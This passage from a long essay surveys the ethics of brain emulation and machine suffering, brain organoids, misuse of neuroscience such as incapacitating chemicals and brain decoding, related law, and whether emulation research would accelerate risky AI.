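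Even a healthy emulation would be at the mercy of whoever controlled its computer. Chomanski compares making one to accepting a genie's offer to turn a frozen embryo into a child whose brain contains a device that lets one man alter the child's personality or kill the child. Accepting would be fine in a world where everyone reliably acted justly, but monstrous in a world of sadists. Chomanski concludes that the ethics of making emulations depends largely on the institutions around them, and he favours many competing institutions over a single central authority. An emulation that could move to another host would depend less on its first one, but each extra host would be another place from which someone could steal a copy.

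### A thousand copies

Copying multiplies experience as well as work. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a company makes 1,000 copies of one emulated person and runs each at ten times human speed for a calendar year:

1,000 copies × 10 years of experience each = 10,000 years of experience

That is about twice as long as writing has existed. If a fault left every copy in pain for the 60 hours from Friday evening until an engineer arrived on Monday morning, together they would experience 600,000 hours of pain, or about 68 years. Slower hardware would reduce these totals. At 1/120 of natural speed, which the Fudan simulation reached, 1,000 copies would together have only about eight years of experience in a year.

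The sum counts every copy separately, but philosophers disagree about whether a thousand programs in exactly the same state have a thousand experiences or one. Copies with different jobs would soon diverge, so the disagreement matters mainly for duplicates that stay identical, such as a backup that a company keeps running in case the first machine fails.

Happiness would multiply in the same way. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider mass-produced minds that could together benefit so much from resources that they would have far stronger claims to them than human beings do. If each copy counts as much as a person, whoever controls the copying can reduce the relative weight of everyone else's interests by making more copies.

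### Metzinger's moratorium

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) that the possible scale of suffering justifies a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that evolution has already caused one explosion of suffering by producing huge numbers of animals that can feel pain, and that a second one in machines could be larger and impossible to reverse. Nobody can calculate the risk without a good theory of consciousness or suffering, and he considers it unethical to take such a large risk without that knowledge. He admits that there may still be no conscious machines many centuries from now.

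Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* includes his earlier comparison of the first conscious machines to infants engineered with mental impairments for research. No ethics committee would let scientists create such infants. The machines might likewise have all kinds of defects that they could feel, and nobody to speak for them.

Metzinger proposes four conditions that anything must meet to suffer. A person with toothache meets all of them. She is conscious, and her brain contains a conscious model of herself. The pain enters that model as something bad that is happening to her. She cannot experience the pain as a mere representation in her brain, so she cannot distance herself from it. If any one condition is not met, there should be no suffering. The child who finds the biscuit tin empty has a reward signal of −0.875, and a program can compute the same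 number. On Metzinger's account, the program would not suffer unless the number also became part of a conscious self-model that the program could not distance itself from.

Engineers might therefore be able to design suffering out, for example by building a machine that always experiences its self-model as a model. Agarwal and Edelman, whom Metzinger cites, note that this would take extra computing power. Metzinger also expects commercial pressure against it, because suffering that a machine could not switch off might motivate it to learn faster across many tasks, which a company might find profitable.

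*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects both Metzinger's proposed ban and his reasoning for it, arguing that the prediction of an explosion of human-like suffering rests on a category error. This objection is weaker if machine suffering need not be human-like, and Metzinger expects that it could be too alien for people to imagine. Another objection is to his assumption that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Hanson expects most emulations to value their lives even if those lives are hard, so someone who gives happiness equal weight could see a 30-year ban as preventing a great many good lives. Metzinger could reply that the ban would only delay them.

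The words "knowingly risks" are also a problem. If Pelczar is right, existing language models may be closer to having minds than most experts believe, so a strict reading could stop much of the AI industry. A lenient reading would exempt any company that said it saw no risk.

I find none of these as damaging as a point that Metzinger concedes himself.

Research that explains suffering well enough to prevent it may also be what first produces it in a machine. A moratorium strict enough to avoid that danger could leave people in 2050 knowing no more about suffering than they did in 2021. Metzinger wants more research on suffering during the moratorium, and brain scans and animal studies could continue, but Sandberg doubts that reasoning alone will resolve the question. Metzinger also relays the philosopher Magnus Vinding's warning that a detailed physical account of suffering would help anyone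 who wanted to cause it. Milder proposals, such as the mitigation measures John Basl favours, would let the work continue under restrictions.

The moratorium has no legal force, and some programmes aim at something close to what it would forbid. Astera says the ultimate mission of its neuroscience programme is to take consciousness "from evolved to engineered". It also hopes to learn whether a mind could move to a new physical medium, and how to tell whether any system is conscious. If the programme succeeds, it would supply the theory that Metzinger says is missing, and much of what someone would need to build a machine that suffers.

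### Brain tissue in a dish

Block's view gives more reason to worry about brain organoids than about software, even software that emulates a brain's organisation. Organoids contain living brain cells, though they lack most of that organisation. Researchers grow these small clumps of human brain tissue from stem cells, which they can make from an adult's skin. Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026) describes a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University that was growing 500 to 600 of them, each about a millimetre wide at a month old. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, says organoids are too small to be brains and have the wrong architecture.

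Their activity is nevertheless brain-like in some ways. According to *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders*, six-month-old organoids have produced electrical activity resembling that of fetuses in middle and late pregnancy. Others, kept alive for more than nine months, grew cells that responded to light. Tangermann (2026), in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, reports that one team kept organoids for five years to study ageing. The fetal comparison concerns only electrical patterns. A fetus also has a body and a whole brain, and scientists disagree about when it becomes conscious, so the resemblance is weak evidence about whether an organoid feels anything.

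Researchers at Stanford joined four organoids to reproduce the pathway that carries pain signals to the brain. The tissue responded to capsaicin, which makes chillies burn. In KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026), the bioethicist Alta Charo explains that this network lacks the circuitry to feel pain. A nerve in an anaesthetised patient can likewise carry a signal that the patient never feels.

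Some groups want to use this tissue as a computer. They send it information as electrical pulses, record its response, and in some experiments feed the results back so that it can learn. Talavera and Ulmann (2025), in *Brain Organoid Computing*, list efficiency and adaptability among the possible benefits, and short lifespan, limited processing power and poor reproducibility among the difficulties. Researchers have trained organoids to play Pac-Man. In October 2026, *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* reported that three organoids working together did significantly better than one at a Braille task, though the scientists were not sure why. These results show that the tissue can process information and change with training, but ordinary software does the Pac-Man and Braille tasks easily, and few people take that as a sign of experience.

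*Ethical Challenges and Governance Strategies for Microphysiological Systems Technology* describes a consensus that organoids are not yet conscious. Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum thinks scientists can test this even though organoids can't report what they feel, as Weiler (2026) reports in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*. According to 5-tv.ru's *Научат думать?*, she and Stanislas Dehaene have proposed eight tests. In one, researchers would give an organoid patterns of electrical pulses and see whether its activity changed when the pattern broke. Similarly, a person who keeps hearing "ba-ba-ba-ba-bu" comes to expect the "bu" and notices if a sequence ends in a fifth "ba" instead, even though that sound is the same as the one before it.

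A pass would be striking because this kind of response may accompany conscious perception in people. But a few lines of code could also detect the broken pattern, and Lau's criticism applies here too, since the test might measure only information processing. A fail would not prove that the tissue felt nothing, because a creature could feel pain without being able to learn sequences. *Brain Organoids*, a review article, mentions another test, the perturbational complexity index, which doctors developed to assess unresponsive patients and which measures how complex the brain's response to a pulse is. Researchers can check the index against patients who later wake up and describe what they experienced, but they can't check it this way in organoids.

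*Modeling neurodegenerative diseases with brain organoids* suggests that an organoid comparable to a 20-week-old fetus might be able to suffer, and that scientists should therefore restrict research on it. An Asia Pacific working group argues in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* that possible sentience would not by itself justify a ban, because scientists already experiment on mice, which certainly are sentient. The group's point about consistency is fair, and it applies to emulated mice too, but it could equally be a reason to allow fewer experiments on living mice. Researchers can also see that something is wrong when a mouse in pain limps, squeals or stops eating, whereas an organoid has no such behaviour to observe.

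## Using brain science against people

People can also misuse brain science without building a mind. The Russian government has already ended a siege with a drug that acts on the brain, and a few people with implants can turn imagined words into text. Controlling what someone feels or chooses is much further off.

### Drugs as weapons

In October 2002, Chechen militants held more than 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian security forces ended the siege with a fine mist of a drug that acts on the brain and spinal cord. *Lost in the Gap* (2023), by the arms-control researchers Michael Crowley and Malcolm Dando, reports that most of the hostages went free, but that the drug killed more than 120 of them, or roughly 13%. Many survivors still have health problems.

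A weapon that incapacitates a crowd with an aerosolised drug draws on ordinary pharmacology. Surgeons have put patients to sleep since the 1840s, though nobody can yet fully explain how the brain produces or loses consciousness. Doctors know from experience which drug has which effect at which dose. But an anaesthetist treats one patient at a time and watches that patient's breathing throughout, which nobody can do for a crowd. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the main treaty on chemical weapons, explains in its *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) that an aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently to the same dose, and the drug has to work fast. The margin between incapacitating people and killing them can therefore be very small.

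The United States studied such chemicals on and off from the 1970s to the early 2000s, for both police and military use. Crowley and Dando know of no evidence that this work led to a weapon, and in 2013 the US government renounced the whole category. According to whistleblowers, Soviet scientists went further in the 1980s by investigating bioregulators, natural substances the body uses to control its own processes, in the hope of altering thought and emotion. One whistleblower said the KGB was particularly interested in changing people's moods. Crowley and Dando found no evidence that anyone made or used such a weapon, though it is unclear whether all the research stopped when the Soviet Union collapsed.

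More recent accusations are hard to check. In a statement to the OPCW, the United States (2025) cited leaked documents as evidence that Iran is pursuing drug-based weapons. Iran has denounced the possession and use of chemical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, and suffered tens of thousands of casualties from Iraqi chemical attacks in the 1980s. Several groups allege that Iran used poisonous chemicals on protesters in January 2026. FDD's *Countering Iran’s Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, says only that this may have happened.

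### What the chemical weapons treaty covers

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its effect on life processes. A sedative clearly fits this definition, but the treaty allows toxic chemicals for some purposes, including law enforcement, so that police can use tear gas. Russia argued that the treaty therefore did not regulate what its security forces did in the theatre.

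On 1 December 2021, the treaty's members decided that using these drugs as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement. The US State Department's *Condition 10(C) Report* gives the vote as 85 to 10. The decision rests partly on a distinction the OPCW's scientific advisers drew between these drugs and tear gas. Tear gas irritates the eyes and airways for a short time, while these drugs act mainly on the brain and their effects may not be temporary.

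Russia rejected the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained that the decision did not name the chemicals it covered and that there were about 10,000 candidates, many with uses in farming and medicine, TASS reported. Iran (2021) had similarly objected to an earlier draft, citing technical ambiguities and legal uncertainty. The complaint about vagueness is partly fair, but a fixed list would go out of date whenever a chemist made something new. The treaty avoids that problem by defining weapons according to their purpose.

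The decision is also narrower than its title might suggest. It covers only aerosols and expressly leaves aside the other purposes that the treaty permits. Hospitals need anaesthetics, so no workable treaty could ban these drugs outright, but medical researchers can learn much that would be useful to a weapons programme.

Bioregulators and toxins fall under both this treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Crowley and Dando quote the arms-control scholar Julian Perry Robinson, who thought this overlap made matters worse because officials responsible for each treaty could leave the problem to those responsible for the other.

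### Is the risk growing?

Crowley and Dando think understanding the brain could be dangerous because it could help someone develop weapons to "attack, subtly influence, or subvert human cognition". Neuroscientists can increasingly trace the circuits that underlie behaviour and work out what bioregulators do in them. Governments pay for large brain research projects, and in China scientists at military medical institutions do much of the work. Some of it uses monkeys to study cognition, which worries Crowley and Dando because earlier weapons scientists also wanted to influence emotion and thought. They accept that the stated aims are benign, but they are also concerned that defence laboratories in many countries publish too little for outsiders to judge their work.

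In a 2025 book, they propose pursuing several kinds of regulation at once, including the two weapons treaties, human rights law, the United Nations drug conventions and professional codes for scientists. Espona (2026), in *Preventing Weaponisation of CNS-acting Chemicals*, reviews the book favorably but notes that the most alarming possibilities it covers remain largely theoretical.

Most of Crowley and Dando's evidence concerns what research might make possible. In one example they give of open interest in weapons, scientists linked to India's defence research organisation wrote in 2018 that they were looking for plant toxins for future use in self-defence, but that is closer to traditional botany than to brain science. The only mass use of a nervous-system drug they describe was in the Moscow siege 24 years ago, and it involved a pharmaceutical.

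Other recent attacks did not depend on new neuroscience either. In November 2026, the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* gave the British view that the norm against chemical weapons is under more pressure than at any time since countries signed the treaty. Its main examples are Russian poisonings and the use of riot-control chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine. These suggest that a government's willingness to break the rules matters more at present than the state of brain research. But if the norm fails, a government that later gets a more precise drug will have less reason to hold back, and outsiders might not know about a secret programme.

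### Reading words from the brain

A program that turns brain recordings into words first learns from many examples which patterns of activity go with which sounds or meanings, then predicts the most likely words for a new pattern. Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, compares this to reading unfamiliar handwriting. Like a phone app that forecasts traffic jams from past records, the program can work without anyone knowing why the patterns arise.

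*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people with brain implants could communicate by saying words in their heads. Existing implants decode the signals produced when a user tries to speak, which is tiring. The study involved four people who could no longer speak intelligibly, three because of the degenerative disease ALS and one because of a stroke. One of them could move only his eyes. Surgeons had placed small grids of electrodes in each person's motor cortex, which helps control the muscles used in speech.

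The researchers began with seven short words, so a random guess would be right 14.3% of the time. In one participant, the program identified 72.6% of imagined words, compared with 97.9% when she tried to say them aloud. Imagined words produced much the same patterns as attempted ones, but weaker, so a program trained only on attempted speech could also decode imagined speech better than chance, even though it wasn't designed to.

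Three of the participants then imagined whole sentences while a computer decoded them in real time. The program had trained on up to an hour of each person's imagined speech, along with earlier recordings of attempted speech. The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words missed + words added) ÷ words in the correct sentence

With a vocabulary of 50 words, the program's word error rates for the three people were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two of them also used a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates from 26% to 54%.

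The team also tested whether it could detect words that it had not asked participants to think. One participant memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. The team could identify each arrow's direction from her brain recordings more accurately than chance. It could not do so when she memorised similar movements as a line drawing, which suggests that she had been silently repeating the names of the arrows' directions. Two others silently counted coloured shapes, and the numbers that the program decoded tended to rise as they counted. But when participants thought freely, for example about a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish.

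The participants were decoded without instruction, but they were cooperating. All had volunteered for the trial and spent hours providing examples, and the team did not test anyone who was trying to keep a secret. The team also tested two safeguards. They trained one program to treat imagined speech as silence, which worked on recordings but still needs testing in live use. They also built a lock that opened only when the user imagined a chosen keyword, and it responded correctly 98.75% of the time for one participant. Both safeguards protect the user from accidents, but they would not help much against the person who runs the device, who could leave them out.

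### Reading meaning without surgery

Researchers can decode some meaning from brain activity recorded outside the skull. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) describes work led by Alexander Huth at the University of Texas at Austin. Three people listened to 16 hours of stories while a scanner recorded their brain activity, and the team used the recordings to train a separate decoder for each person. On new stories, the decoders usually got the gist but not the exact words. When one listener heard a speaker say she didn't have her driving licence yet, the decoder produced text saying she hadn't started learning to drive.

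A decoder trained on one person failed on another. Listeners could also defeat their own decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. The method therefore needed cooperation, both during many hours of training and during use. Everyone the team scanned was a member of the laboratory, so the volunteers were highly cooperative. The team evidently did not regard the ability to resist decoding as permanent protection. In a *Reporting Summary* (2023), Huth explains that the team withheld the data from the resistance test from public release because somebody might use it to find ways around the resistance.

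Newer work has broadened what researchers can decode from brain activity. Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, generated written descriptions of videos that people were watching or remembering, using decoders trained on brain activity from silent viewing. He calls the method an interpretive interface and does not claim that it reproduces the contents of a mind. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, combined data from 723 people who read or listened to a total of five million words. Accuracy kept improving as they added data, but scalp electrodes, which are cheap and portable, gave worse results than sensors that measure the brain's magnetic fields. In 2026, *Brain-CLIPLM* suggested that scalp recordings are better suited to recovering a few keywords than a full sentence. A language model can build a plausible sentence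 from those keywords, so much of a fluent result may come from the model.

The design of an experiment can also make a decoder look better than it is. Researchers often show people a word or picture to tell them what to think about. If they test the decoder on brain activity recorded while that cue is visible, it may be detecting what people see rather than what they are thinking. A 2024 paper on this problem is titled *Using data from cue presentations results in grossly overestimating semantic BCI performance* (a BCI is a brain-computer interface). Horikawa's participants read a prompt before recalling each video, so he considered a version of this objection. He replied that the decoder's descriptions improved once participants began recalling the video, but agreed that spontaneous thoughts such as daydreams would be a better test.

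Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, think press coverage has made the technology sound far more finished than it is. They compare it to consumer genetic testing, which commentators once expected to lead to designer babies. They still take the privacy problem seriously, and argue that it depends on which signals a device reads. Signals that direct the mouth and tongue usually mean that someone is trying to speak. Signals that carry meaning also occur when a person watches a film or thinks privately, so a device that reads them is more likely to reveal something the person meant to keep private. Sankaran and Chiong would not ban devices that read meaning, because some strokes destroy the part of the brain that the other kind relies on. They also acknowledge that Kunz's results make the distinction less clear.

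Many misuses of brain data would not require decoding anyone's thoughts. Ienca points out that a company could use the data to estimate a person's risk of depression, much as an insurer might use genetic data. Companies already sell devices that estimate tiredness or concentration. An employer could use these estimates to choose whom to promote, and inaccurate estimates would harm employees as much as accurate ones.

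### Changing mood or choice

Brain stimulation depends on knowing where to apply a current and what it tends to do. Doctors have learned much of this by treating patients. Electrodes deep in the brain relieve the tremor of Parkinson's disease, and some patients have become impulsive or unusually elated after receiving them, so a current can affect mood and choices. Producing a particular mood on purpose is much harder. In a trial that Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues published in 2017, surgeons implanted electrodes in 90 people with severe depression, and 60 of them received current for six months. About 20% of the 60 improved substantially, compared with 17% of the others. More patients improved over the next two years, but everyone received current during that time, so the trial no longer had a comparison group.

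Magnetic pulses can stimulate the brain without surgery, and they help some people with depression. Treatment normally takes several weeks of sessions in which the patient sits still under a coil, so the technique is a poor tool for covert control. The World Economic Forum's scenario of thousands of implants steering a person's thoughts is even further away. The most heavily implanted participant in Kunz's study had 384 electrodes, all in one part of the brain, and the researchers used them to record its activity, not to change it.

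People have tried to use brain science to control others even when they understood the brain poorly. Sankaran and Chiong describe a 1970s research programme on using brain surgery and electrical stimulation to control unrest in American cities. President Nixon's Justice Department paid for it jointly with the National Institute of Mental Health. The programme attributed the violence partly to faulty brains in Black Americans, rather than to racism. This theory was wrong, but operations based on it would still damage the brain. Civil rights groups including the NAACP opposed the programme, and the Congressional Black Caucus led opposition in Washington to such surgery. State legislatures, following Oregon and California, produced most of the eventual regulation.

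The same devices could help people governments have abused. Geneva Academy's *Neurotechnologies and the Prevention of Torture* (2026) suggests that changing brain states linked to anxiety and depression could improve treatment for torture survivors. It also proposes wearable sensors that would alert inspectors when detainees show signs of distress. But abusive prison staff could use the readings to learn how a detainee responds to pressure, so whether the sensors protected anyone would depend on who saw the data.

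### Laws on brain devices and brain data

In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. Smedley (2025) calls it the first global framework of its kind and says it took six years of work. It covers devices from design to disposal. The Canada, Germany and UK National Commissions for UNESCO (2026) list surveillance, coercion and military use among the risks it responds to. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, it is addressed to companies and research organisations as well as governments, but it is not legally binding.

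Some national and state laws have more force. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American headset maker, to delete the brain data of a former senator, Guido Girardi. In the United States, Colorado and California changed their privacy laws in 2024 so that data from the nervous system counts as sensitive, and Montana and Connecticut have since passed their own protections. Colorado's law covers such data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. California's excludes anything inferred from other kinds of data, such as a mood guessed from typing speed. Both laws deal mainly with businesses, so they offer little protection from police or intelligence agencies.

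Ienca argues that consent is the right test for decoding a particular thought but does not work well for inferences about traits. A patient may agree to an implant that turns her attempts at speech into text, but the same recordings could also show how fast her disease is progressing. He would let companies use data only for the purpose they collected it for, and have an independent body check that they do. For military uses, *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (2025), a primer from the United Nations disarmament institute (UNIDIR), considers export controls, existing arms-control agreements and new approaches.

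### How much understanding these harms require

Several of these harms don't require a full understanding of the brain, partly because an abuser can tolerate results that a doctor could not. No anaesthetist could keep practising if 13% of her patients died. A speech implant that gets half the words wrong frustrates its user, but an interrogator who has already decided that a prisoner is guilty might find it accurate enough.

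Reading the thoughts of a stranger who resists would require a decoder that works without the hours of willing training that current decoders need. Better sensors and far more data might make this possible without much new theory, since d'Ascoli and colleagues' results improved with more data alone. Reliably steering a person's choices without their noticing would probably require knowing how a brain reaches a decision, and nobody is close to knowing that. Slowing basic research might delay such steering, but it would do little about drugs that hospitals already stock or headsets that companies already sell. Limits on use and independent inspection are more promising for those.

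## Whether slow progress makes the danger smaller

Running a person as software is still far off, and many people find that reassuring. If the science takes decades, society can watch the early results and make rules before anyone copies a human being. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* puts uploading several decades away, perhaps centuries, and concludes that nobody has to decide yet whether to allow it. The article says there is a case for holding back the sciences that lead to uploading, but notes that they have many other uses, most of them good.

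Researchers will also copy small animals first. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT's McGovern Institute, thinks the best-grounded route to emulation starts with a small worm's nervous system. Researchers would emulate a mouse well before a person, so regulators could learn from the mouse how long an emulation stays faithful to its original and how the public reacts.

Emulating a human brain would also be hard to hide, so a government that wanted to license such a project would have little trouble finding it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work on emulation worldwide. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and at least 1,000 laboratory workers.

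### The Human Brain Project

Confident forecasts of a simulated brain have been wrong before. In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that scientists could build a working model of a human brain within ten years. In 2013, the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of its two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter complaining that the project was too narrow and badly run. A mediator agreed with many of their complaints, and the project changed its leadership and put less weight on simulating a whole brain.

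The European Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, and nobody had simulated a human brain in the sense Markram had described. His best-known simulation, from a related Swiss project, covered about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. A human brain has 2.8 million times as many neurons. The European project left a detailed atlas of the human brain, shared computing services for researchers, and computer models that doctors are testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery.

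A badly managed project is weak evidence about how fast a well-managed one could go. But the people who promised a brain in ten years knew the field well, and they were wrong by decades.

### Testing neuroscience on a microchip

Better data might not have been enough. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked in 2017 whether the usual methods of neuroscience could explain a system if researchers could record everything in it. They needed a system people already understood so that they could check the answers, and they chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor used in the Apple I computer. An Atari games console used a close variant. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. A simulation based on this map could run the original games.

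Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal. They first disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study what an animal can no longer do after damage to one part of its brain. Nearly half of the transistors were necessary for all three games, and a similar number made no difference. A few hundred mattered for only one or two games. Even these do small general jobs, such as helping to add two digits, that one game happened to need and another did not. It would therefore be a mistake to call any of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

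They also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. Some transistors seemed strongly tuned to particular brightness levels, but this didn't explain how the chip produced a picture. When they averaged the activity over whole regions of the chip, they saw rhythms like those electrodes record in brains. One statistical method found patterns matching the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory, but Jonas and Kording could recognise these because they already knew how the chip worked. None of the methods revealed what an engineering student learns about a processor, which is that it fetches an instruction, decodes it and moves numbers between a few small stores and a unit that does arithmetic.

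Some of these methods may work better on brains than they did on the 6502, because a brain contains large groups of similar cells and usually survives the loss of any one of them. Three old games are also a poor sample of what a processor can do. Even so, the study gives gradualists a good argument. If complete wiring and perfect recordings of 3,510 parts did not yield an explanation, the same data on 86 billion neurons may not yield one quickly either.

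Slow progress in explaining brains does not guarantee slow progress in building working simulations of parts of them. The enthusiasts' simulation played *Donkey Kong* correctly, and it would have done so even if nobody had understood the chip's overall design, because the enthusiasts had an accurate map of the chip and knew exactly what a transistor does.

### Useful pieces before a whole mind

The 2026 post against emulation research agrees that the work will be slow, but predicts that partial emulations will appear long before a whole one. A partial emulation might have none of the human motives that a complete human emulation would start with.

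The gap between the two could last many years. Researchers can study a millisecond-long pulse more easily than a day-long change in gene activity, and common cells more easily than rare ones.

In principle, a team could spend 95% of its time building a scanner that produced no data, then switch it on and get all the data at once. The writer thinks this very unlikely, because scanning methods usually start out expensive and noisy and then improve gradually.

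Machine learning makes the problem worse. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to learn from small animals how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, and then apply the result to larger brains, where nobody can record every cell. This is sensible science, but a team under pressure might go further. If it had the wiring of a brain region but did not know how the synapses change overnight, it could insert an adjustable learning rule and train the program until it did well on memory tests. The program would remember things, though perhaps not in the way a person does. It might behave like its original at first, then less and less so as the artificial rule shaped more of what it knew.

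Researchers have no good way to measure whether a program is still human, but they can easily measure whether it is useful, so each gap they fill by training is likely to improve the program's abilities more than its resemblance to a human. The team would also have shown AI developers how to turn a piece of a brain into a more capable machine.

The writer doubts that secrecy could prevent this. Files can leak, and people who change jobs still remember which experiments failed.

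Another possible way to avoid the danger is to copy a brain without trying to learn anything from it. The team would scan the brain, refuse to look for general principles, and disband without publishing if the copy did not work. This might be possible with a scanner that recorded every atom and a computer that could simulate them all. But real teams would need shortcuts, such as models of each cell type and trial runs on small pieces of tissue, and these are partial emulations. A team could also probably copy a small piece of cortex before it could copy a whole brain, and anyone with the same tools could make many copies of that piece, connect them and train the result.

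The writer admits to giving little argument that pure copying would fail, but Byrnes's examples, such as learned taste aversions, provide some support for that claim.

A team could also leave out learning and copy only the brain's fast electrical activity. That would keep the learning rules from AI developers, but in the writer's view a copy that could not learn would be about as useful as a language model, which people already have. The learning rules make an emulation worth building, and they are also what an AI developer would most want to take from it.

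### How opinion changed after 2009

People worried about AI once viewed emulation more favorably. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) reports an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. Salamon gives three ways it might help. People could use what they know of human psychology to choose whom to emulate and to design institutions for emulations. Many fast copies could monitor later, less humanlike machines. And researchers who thought faster could rely more on theory and less on enormous computing power.

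All of these benefits require a finished emulation. At a two-day workshop after the 2011 summit, participants considered what might happen before then, including the possibility that somebody would first build AI from the brain's principles. They had many reasons for and against speeding up emulation technology, and decided mainly on timing. Speeding it up would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare, so their best guess was that nobody should do it. The organisers acknowledged many weaknesses in how they had collected these opinions.

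Bostrom (2014) argues in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that emulation technology would probably produce a crude emulation, with a distorted, partly human mind, before anyone could make a faithful one. Even earlier, emulation research would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI", his term for AI that borrows elements of the brain without copying it faithfully. He considers this a worse route than working out intelligence mathematically because a builder could succeed without fully understanding the result, which he compares to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers.

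One reader of the 2011 workshop's report questioned the order, arguing that knowing how neurons work does not tell anyone how to assemble a mind from them, any more than knowing how transistors work tells anyone how to write an AI. Another answered that evolution has already assembled neurons into minds, so engineers have an example to copy, and that some parts of the brain are simpler than the whole. This answer is persuasive about the simpler parts but less so about general intelligence, which may depend on many parts working together.

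A later paper comparing routes to AGI suggested that the choice of tools could affect whether emulation or brain-inspired AI comes first. It argued that much of the brain's information processing happens at scales smaller than a cell, so emulation would need extremely small probes, and that developing them would help emulation more than brain-inspired AI. But probes that fine might also show how synapses change during learning, which would be very useful to people building brain-inspired AI.

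### When the gamble pays

The post's argument can be written as a bet. Suppose that finishing an emulation is worth B and stalling partway does harm C, measured in the same units. A project that gets far enough to matter has a probability p of finishing, and otherwise it stalls. On average, the research does more good than harm when

pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(B + C)

If the chance of finishing is 5%, the research is worth doing only if a stalled project would do less than a nineteenth as much harm as a finished one would do good. The writer thinks stalling is much more likely than finishing, so even a fairly small harm from stalling would be enough to rule the research out.

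The answer changes if other people would release the same fragments anyway. If there is an 80% chance that they would do so at about the same time, the project is responsible for only a fifth of the expected harm, so C falls by 80%. But if AI developers get the fragments from somebody else, they may build dangerous AI before the emulation is ready, so B falls too. The numbers below are invented to show how these effects interact.

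| Illustrative case | B | C | Chance of finishing must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stall does as much harm as success does good | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| A stall does half as much harm | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Same, but others would probably release the fragments | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Same, but AI built from them removes most of the benefit | 20 | 10 | 33% |

The defence that others would do it anyway is therefore weaker than it seems. It works best if competitors already have the fragments but still need several years to use them, and the emulation project can finish first. If competitors would otherwise have found the fragments ten years later, the project has taken away ten years that society could have used to prepare, and most of C remains.

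B may also be smaller than supporters hope. A commenter on the post pointed out that people with enhanced emulations would become far more powerful than everyone else, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well. If a finished emulation would do more harm than good, the project would not be justified however likely it was to succeed. 80,000 Hours thinks work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI are very dangerous and the work makes it substantially more likely that emulation arrives first.

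The 2026 memo roughly estimates one part of C, how much sooner other AI would arrive because of emulation research. It estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million would be about 7% of annual world spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying these gives about 0.2%, so the money would speed up AI by less than a day for every year remaining until AGI.

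An average of this kind could miss a rare but important discovery. The memo considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience finds something that saves AI developers five years. That raises the 3% figure to 10% and the effect of $100 million to about two and a half days per year. Both estimates assume that a dollar spent on emulation is no more likely to produce the discovery than a dollar spent on other relevant neuroscience. The post's writer would reject that assumption, because an emulation project has to work on the processes that make people intelligent, while most laboratories can avoid them.

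### Mice, chimpanzees and unreadable copies

One of the post's readers defended emulation on the grounds that it could start with animals. A sensible project would go from flies to mice and then perhaps to small primates, and the reader was confident that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence, however long it ran. People would not need to be geniuses to test it against living mice, and they would find out whether some neglected protein mattered long before they copied anything able to modify itself. Researchers would also get feedback faster than if they tried to enhance human intelligence biologically, where they might wait years for a child to grow old enough to test.

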